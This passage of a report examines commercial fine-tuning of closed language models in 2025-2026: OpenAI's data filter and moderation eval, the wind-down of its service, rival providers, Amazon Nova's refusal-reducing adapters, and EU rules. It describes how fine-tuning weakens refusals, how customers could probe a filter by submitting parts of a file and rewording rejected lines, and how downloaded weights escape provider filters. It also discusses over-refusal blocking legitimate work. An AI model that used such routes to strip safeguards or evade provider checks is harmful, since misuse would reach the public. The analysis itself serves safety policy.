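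A reply in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* points to a conflict between OpenAI's two checks. To help a model pass the moderation eval, a customer might add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training file. But OpenAI's data filter may then reject the file because of the requests, which would block one of the few repairs a customer can make.

### Whether providers should disclose more

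Customers in these threads want to know which examples OpenAI flags and how many it allows. One asks how anyone whose 1,000 examples include a single flagged political comment could know what to change. Another asks why OpenAI "no longer" identifies the flagged lines, which suggests it once did.

Without this information, honest customers delete more than they need to. The academic researcher objected that removing data would make the trained model impossible to compare with others. Deleting examples can also make a model worse in ways that are hard to notice, because the remaining file no longer represents the inputs the model will receive.

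The argument for secrecy is that the same information would help people with bad intentions. They could aim just below a known limit or keep rewording any line the provider identified as rejected. OpenAI makes a related choice for its Playground, the web page where developers try out its models. According to OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, it accepts some false alarms there in order to miss less harmful content.

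Keeping the filter's details secret gives only partial protection, because customers already learn about it by submitting parts of a file and seeing which ones pass. Malicious customers could do the same, though a long series of rejections might attract the provider's attention. The secrecy also burdens honest customers whenever their files are rejected, and they have less reason to keep trying.

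Providers probably shouldn't publish the exact threshold, but telling a customer which lines caused a rejection is easier to defend. Microsoft already names the harm types, and its messages sometimes include line numbers. Identifying the lines gives malicious customers some help, so a provider should also limit repeated attempts and rely on the later checks.

Customers doing content moderation and similar work need the lines that the filter rejects, so more detailed messages would not be enough. They need someone to review the purpose of the job and allow an exception, an option Amazon offers in some cases. The academic researcher asked OpenAI to approve the political dataset and had received no reply a month later.

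## 2025 and 2026: which models can still be trained, and with which safeguards

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, the service involved in most of the experiments and complaints described so far. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have kept theirs. Amazon also offers approved customers a version of its Nova models that refuses fewer requests.

### OpenAI's closure

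OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retiring products, gives three dates for the closure.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI plans to keep running existing fine-tuned models after the service closes, until it retires the model each one started from. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but may give less if it has safety or compliance concerns. As of August 2026, it had set no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, but it had scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 for removal on 23 October 2026. The last two are pretrained models,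 so after their removal OpenAI would no longer host customer models that started without RLHF.

After January 2027, customers can keep using a fine-tuned model but cannot correct it with more training. If a company then finds that its version of GPT-4.1 refuses too few harmful requests, it can rewrite its prompts, add its own filter or go back to a model that has not been fine-tuned. OpenAI has always told customers to run their own evaluations, but it planned to shut down Evals, the platform it built for this, on 30 November 2026, five weeks before the last training jobs. It refers customers to a different tool, Promptfoo.

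OpenAI already offered few starting models when it announced the closure. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complains that only GPT-4.1 variants were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. The supervised list may have been slightly longer, since the customer whose jobs failed in the May 2026 outage had also been training GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* confirms that only o4-mini supported reinforcement fine-tuning, so if OpenAI removed it on schedule in October, customers lost that method about eleven weeks before the official closing date.

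OpenAI apparently never let customers in general train a GPT-5 model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* described reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 as a private beta that the company was refining with dozens of customers before a wider release. That release did not reach OpenAI's self-serve platform, and OpenAI has confirmed that it won't add models while it winds down self-serve fine-tuning, according to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI recommends newer models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, to customers who will soon lose their fine-tuned models, but only for use with prompts, without fine-tuning.

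OpenAI's stated reason is that customers need fine-tuning less. Its email to developers, quoted by Sawers, said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster". In 2023 it had argued nearly the opposite, promoting fine-tuning partly because it had let testers shorten their prompts by up to 90%. Both claims could have been true when OpenAI made them, since a model that reliably follows a short instruction doesn't need hundreds of training examples.

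OpenAI does not mention safety in the quoted parts of the email or in the published timetable. A forum user suspects the reason is a shortage of computing power, and Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, calls fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for vendors as well as users. Neither offers evidence of OpenAI's reasons. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for the prompt-based methods that the article presents as the successor to fine-tuning.

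### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google used to offer fine-tuning through two services. The simpler one, the Gemini API for individual developers, has had no trainable model since Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025. In *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025), Google promised to bring the feature back and directed customers in the meantime to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

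For a while, the business platform also lacked fine-tuning for the newest models. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a customer who, in spring 2026, was running a product on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro due to shut down in June and could not yet train any Gemini 3 model to replace it. By July, Google Cloud's instructions used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the starting model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record general availability for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning has been in preview in Google's web console since September.

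All of these are Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. Google released four larger or newer Gemini 4 models in October and November without announcing fine-tuning for any of them. The customer with the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had to choose between a smaller model they could fine-tune and a stronger one they apparently could not.

Google has also made it easier to use a model from the middle of a training run. The service keeps intermediate checkpoints unless the customer turns this off, and in Google Cloud's example each checkpoint has its own endpoint. Early checkpoints can be less safe than the final model, so evaluating only the final one could be misleading here as well.

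OpenAI's timetable does not mention Microsoft's separate service for training OpenAI models. In May 2026, Microsoft still listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning, along with several open-weight models. In February, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue to train the two GPT-4o models "only on Microsoft Foundry", Microsoft's platform for AI applications. A company that misses OpenAI's January deadline may therefore still be able to train a model of the same name at Microsoft, where Microsoft's four harm types would apply instead of OpenAI's 13 categories.

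Microsoft also went further than OpenAI with GPT-5. Its May 2026 update (Microsoft, 2026) announced general availability of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but with "gated" access; customers need an invitation, according to Microsoft's guide. Microsoft pauses any reinforcement job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then resume the job or deploy the latest checkpoint, so this is another way a partly trained model can enter use.

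Microsoft says that a user with the ordinary role can train a model but not deploy it, so someone with more authority in the customer's organisation may have to approve the result. This safeguard could catch a bad model that passed the automatic checks, if that person tests it.

Anthropic still offered only Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning, and only through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability in November 2024. Bedrock trains a separate copy of the starting model for each customer, which is consistent with the other evidence that customers start from an aligned model. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed the March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku, in one US region. By October 2026, Google's platform was offering the newer Claude Haiku 5.5.

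| Provider | Closed language models open to training | Restrictions | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active customers only, until 6 January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 | GPT-4o models for current customers; GPT-5 by invitation | June 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Business platform only | November 2026 |
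| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Through Amazon Bedrock | July 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, Nova 2 Lite | None listed | July 2026 |

### What a "reduced" model can mean

The table shows that customers can rarely train a provider's best model. People sometimes call the trainable models "reduced", which can refer to their size, age or safeguards. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is smaller than Google's best model. Claude 3 Haiku was small when Anthropic released it and is now old as well. Being small or old doesn't mean that Google or Anthropic weakened a model's refusals before customers began to train it.

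A model's size and age can still affect safety indirectly. In the experiments with insecure code, larger models were generally more prone to emergent misalignment, so a provider that offers only small models for training may avoid some of that risk. Older models went through older alignment training, so customers who can train only those may inherit weaknesses that the provider has since fixed in newer models.

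Providers market models with deliberately weaker safeguards under separate names or programmes. Google offers "cyber permissive" versions of several Gemini 4 models only to approved organisations that defend computer systems. Its platform also carries Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets verified organisations use certain Claude models without the default restrictions on dual-use security work, which is work that can help attackers as well as defenders, such as finding a flaw in a program. Google Cloud's announcements of new trainable models include none of these versions.

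These products are indirect evidence that OpenAI and other providers don't secretly start customers' jobs from a weakened copy, which makes the ordinary aligned model a still more likely starting point. Companies evidently give models with weaker refusals only to customers they have checked, and loading such a copy for anyone who uploads a file would undercut that policy. The evidence is only indirect because the restricted versions are from 2026 and involve other companies.

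### Amazon Nova's adjustable moderation

Amazon is unusually open about how it weakens a model's refusals. In October 2025, AWS announced in *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) that customers with an approved business use could adjust the safeguards on Nova Lite and Nova Pro by applying through their Amazon account manager. The option is meant for customers like those who complained on OpenAI's forum that safeguards blocked their legitimate work. Amazon's examples include a media company that summarises scripts with mature language and a security team that needs a sample phishing email to train employees.

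Nova has two main layers of protection, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*. The core model is aligned, so it has learned to refuse. A separate "output model" then checks the core model's answers while it is in use. Amazon divides the adjustable safeguards into four areas:

- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances;
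- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying;
- fairness, which concerns bias and culture;
- security, which concerns malware and other malicious content.

Amazon offers these in only three combinations: security alone, the other three together, or all four. Some protections stay on in every case, including those that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy.

An example with invented numbers shows why Amazon has to adjust both layers. Suppose the core model refuses 90% of a customer's legitimate requests and the output model blocks half of the remaining answers, so only 5% of requests succeed. Turning off the output model for this kind of content would raise that to 10%, because the core model would still refuse the rest. Lowering the core model's refusals to 40% without changing the output model would raise it to 30%. Doing both would raise it to 60%.

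In 2026, AWS's *Teaching models to forget* explained that Amazon changes the core model by using preference training to make a LoRA adapter that reduces refusals in the approved areas. Amazon gives the finished adapter to the customer and, when the customer sends requests to the adapted model, also sets the output model to match the approved areas. Amazon trains and tests the adapter itself, whereas in an ordinary fine-tuning job the customer's data may change refusals unintentionally.

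Amazon measured refusals for Nova 2 Lite before and after adding an adapter.

| Test prompts | Refused by the ordinary model | Refused with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.1% | 47.0% |

The adapter cut refusals by half or more in every row, but the model still refused nearly half of the security prompts, so an approved security company would often meet refusals. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86.4% to 85.2%, and scores for following instructions and writing code each fell by less than two points.

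These results also confirm that Nova's refusals are largely in its weights. Amazon says customers can't get around them by rewording prompts because the model learned them in alignment training. A small adapter changed the refusals a great deal and left other abilities almost intact, as expected from research on LoRA.

Amazon's figures don't support its claim that the adapted model behaves identically to the ordinary one in areas the customer has not unlocked. To test this, Amazon would need to unlock only one area, such as security, and measure refusals in the other three. It reports results for a single adapted model, whose refusals fell in all four areas. It also gives no figures for the fixed protections, such as those for children. This matters because training other models on one narrow kind of content has changed their behaviour much more widely.

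The red-team row is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Red-team prompts are attempts to make a model misbehave, and Amazon does not state how many it used or which subjects they covered. The lower refusal rate is what Amazon intended if all the prompts fell within the four areas, but if some fell outside, the adapter weakened refusals that should have stayed. Amazon treats the refusals in its tests as obstacles to legitimate work, but the rates don't measure how many of the answered requests were legitimate. The approval process has to establish that, and Amazon doesn't publish the criteria for approval.

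### Starting before alignment

Amazon also lets some customers start training a closed model before its alignment is complete. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late to teach a model a company's specialised knowledge thoroughly. Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, therefore lets customers start from earlier stages of Nova's training as well as from the finished model.

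Nova Forge is an exception to the pattern since 2023, in which customers of large closed models have usually trained the aligned version. A model taken from an early enough stage of training has not yet learned to refuse, so someone has to teach it afterwards. Nova Forge includes a "responsible AI toolkit" (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025), which customers can use to build their own safety guardrails. Amazon presents the toolkit as a feature that customers can use, which leaves open whether they must use it and whether Amazon tests the result. A Nova Forge customer takes on much more of the work of making the model safe than a customer who uploads a small file to OpenAI.

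### Hosts that train open-weight models

The large cloud companies also train open-weight models for their customers. AWS added 12 models with between 1.5 billion and about 120 billion weights, which customers can train without managing any machines (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). They include several Qwen models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft offers the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Companies will therefore still be able to pay another provider to train an OpenAI model after OpenAI's own service closes.

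Customers can usually tell from a model's name whether it is aligned, but Llama and Qwen 3 use opposite naming conventions. All seven Llama models that Bedrock listed for fine-tuning in July 2026 have "Instruct" in their names, which marks the versions trained to follow instructions. A Llama model without that word, such as "Llama 3.1 8B", is normally the pretrained version. Qwen 3 instead adds "Base" to the names of its pretrained models and nothing to the names of its post-trained ones, so "Qwen3 14B" in Amazon's list is an aligned model.

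Thinking Machines' Tinker offers both kinds of starting model. Together AI, another company that specialises in open-weight models, also trains them for customers. Both companies let customers download their trained weights, which the services for GPT, Gemini and Claude do not. Customers can then run the model elsewhere, where the provider's use-time filters and account bans don't apply.

Hosts also differ in how much of the model they train. According to *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, Google Cloud offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1, and full fine-tuning can produce better quality because it adjusts every weight. The choice of method may matter less for safety than the customer's data, since researchers have weakened Llama's refusals with both methods.

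A strict data filter is less useful at an open-weight host than at OpenAI, because anyone the host rejects can train the same model elsewhere. Customers with harmless data would benefit more from a test of the finished model, because they could try to repair any weakened refusals themselves.

### When EU rules treat the customer as a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it was trained. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If a customer can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³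 for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these limits. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, three passes over a file of 10 million tokens take very roughly one 500,000th of the original computation. Because the test measures only computation, a customer whose small file removed most of a model's refusals would still not become its provider under this rule. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, under which a company can become the provider of the whole system by substantially modifying it or changing its purpose.
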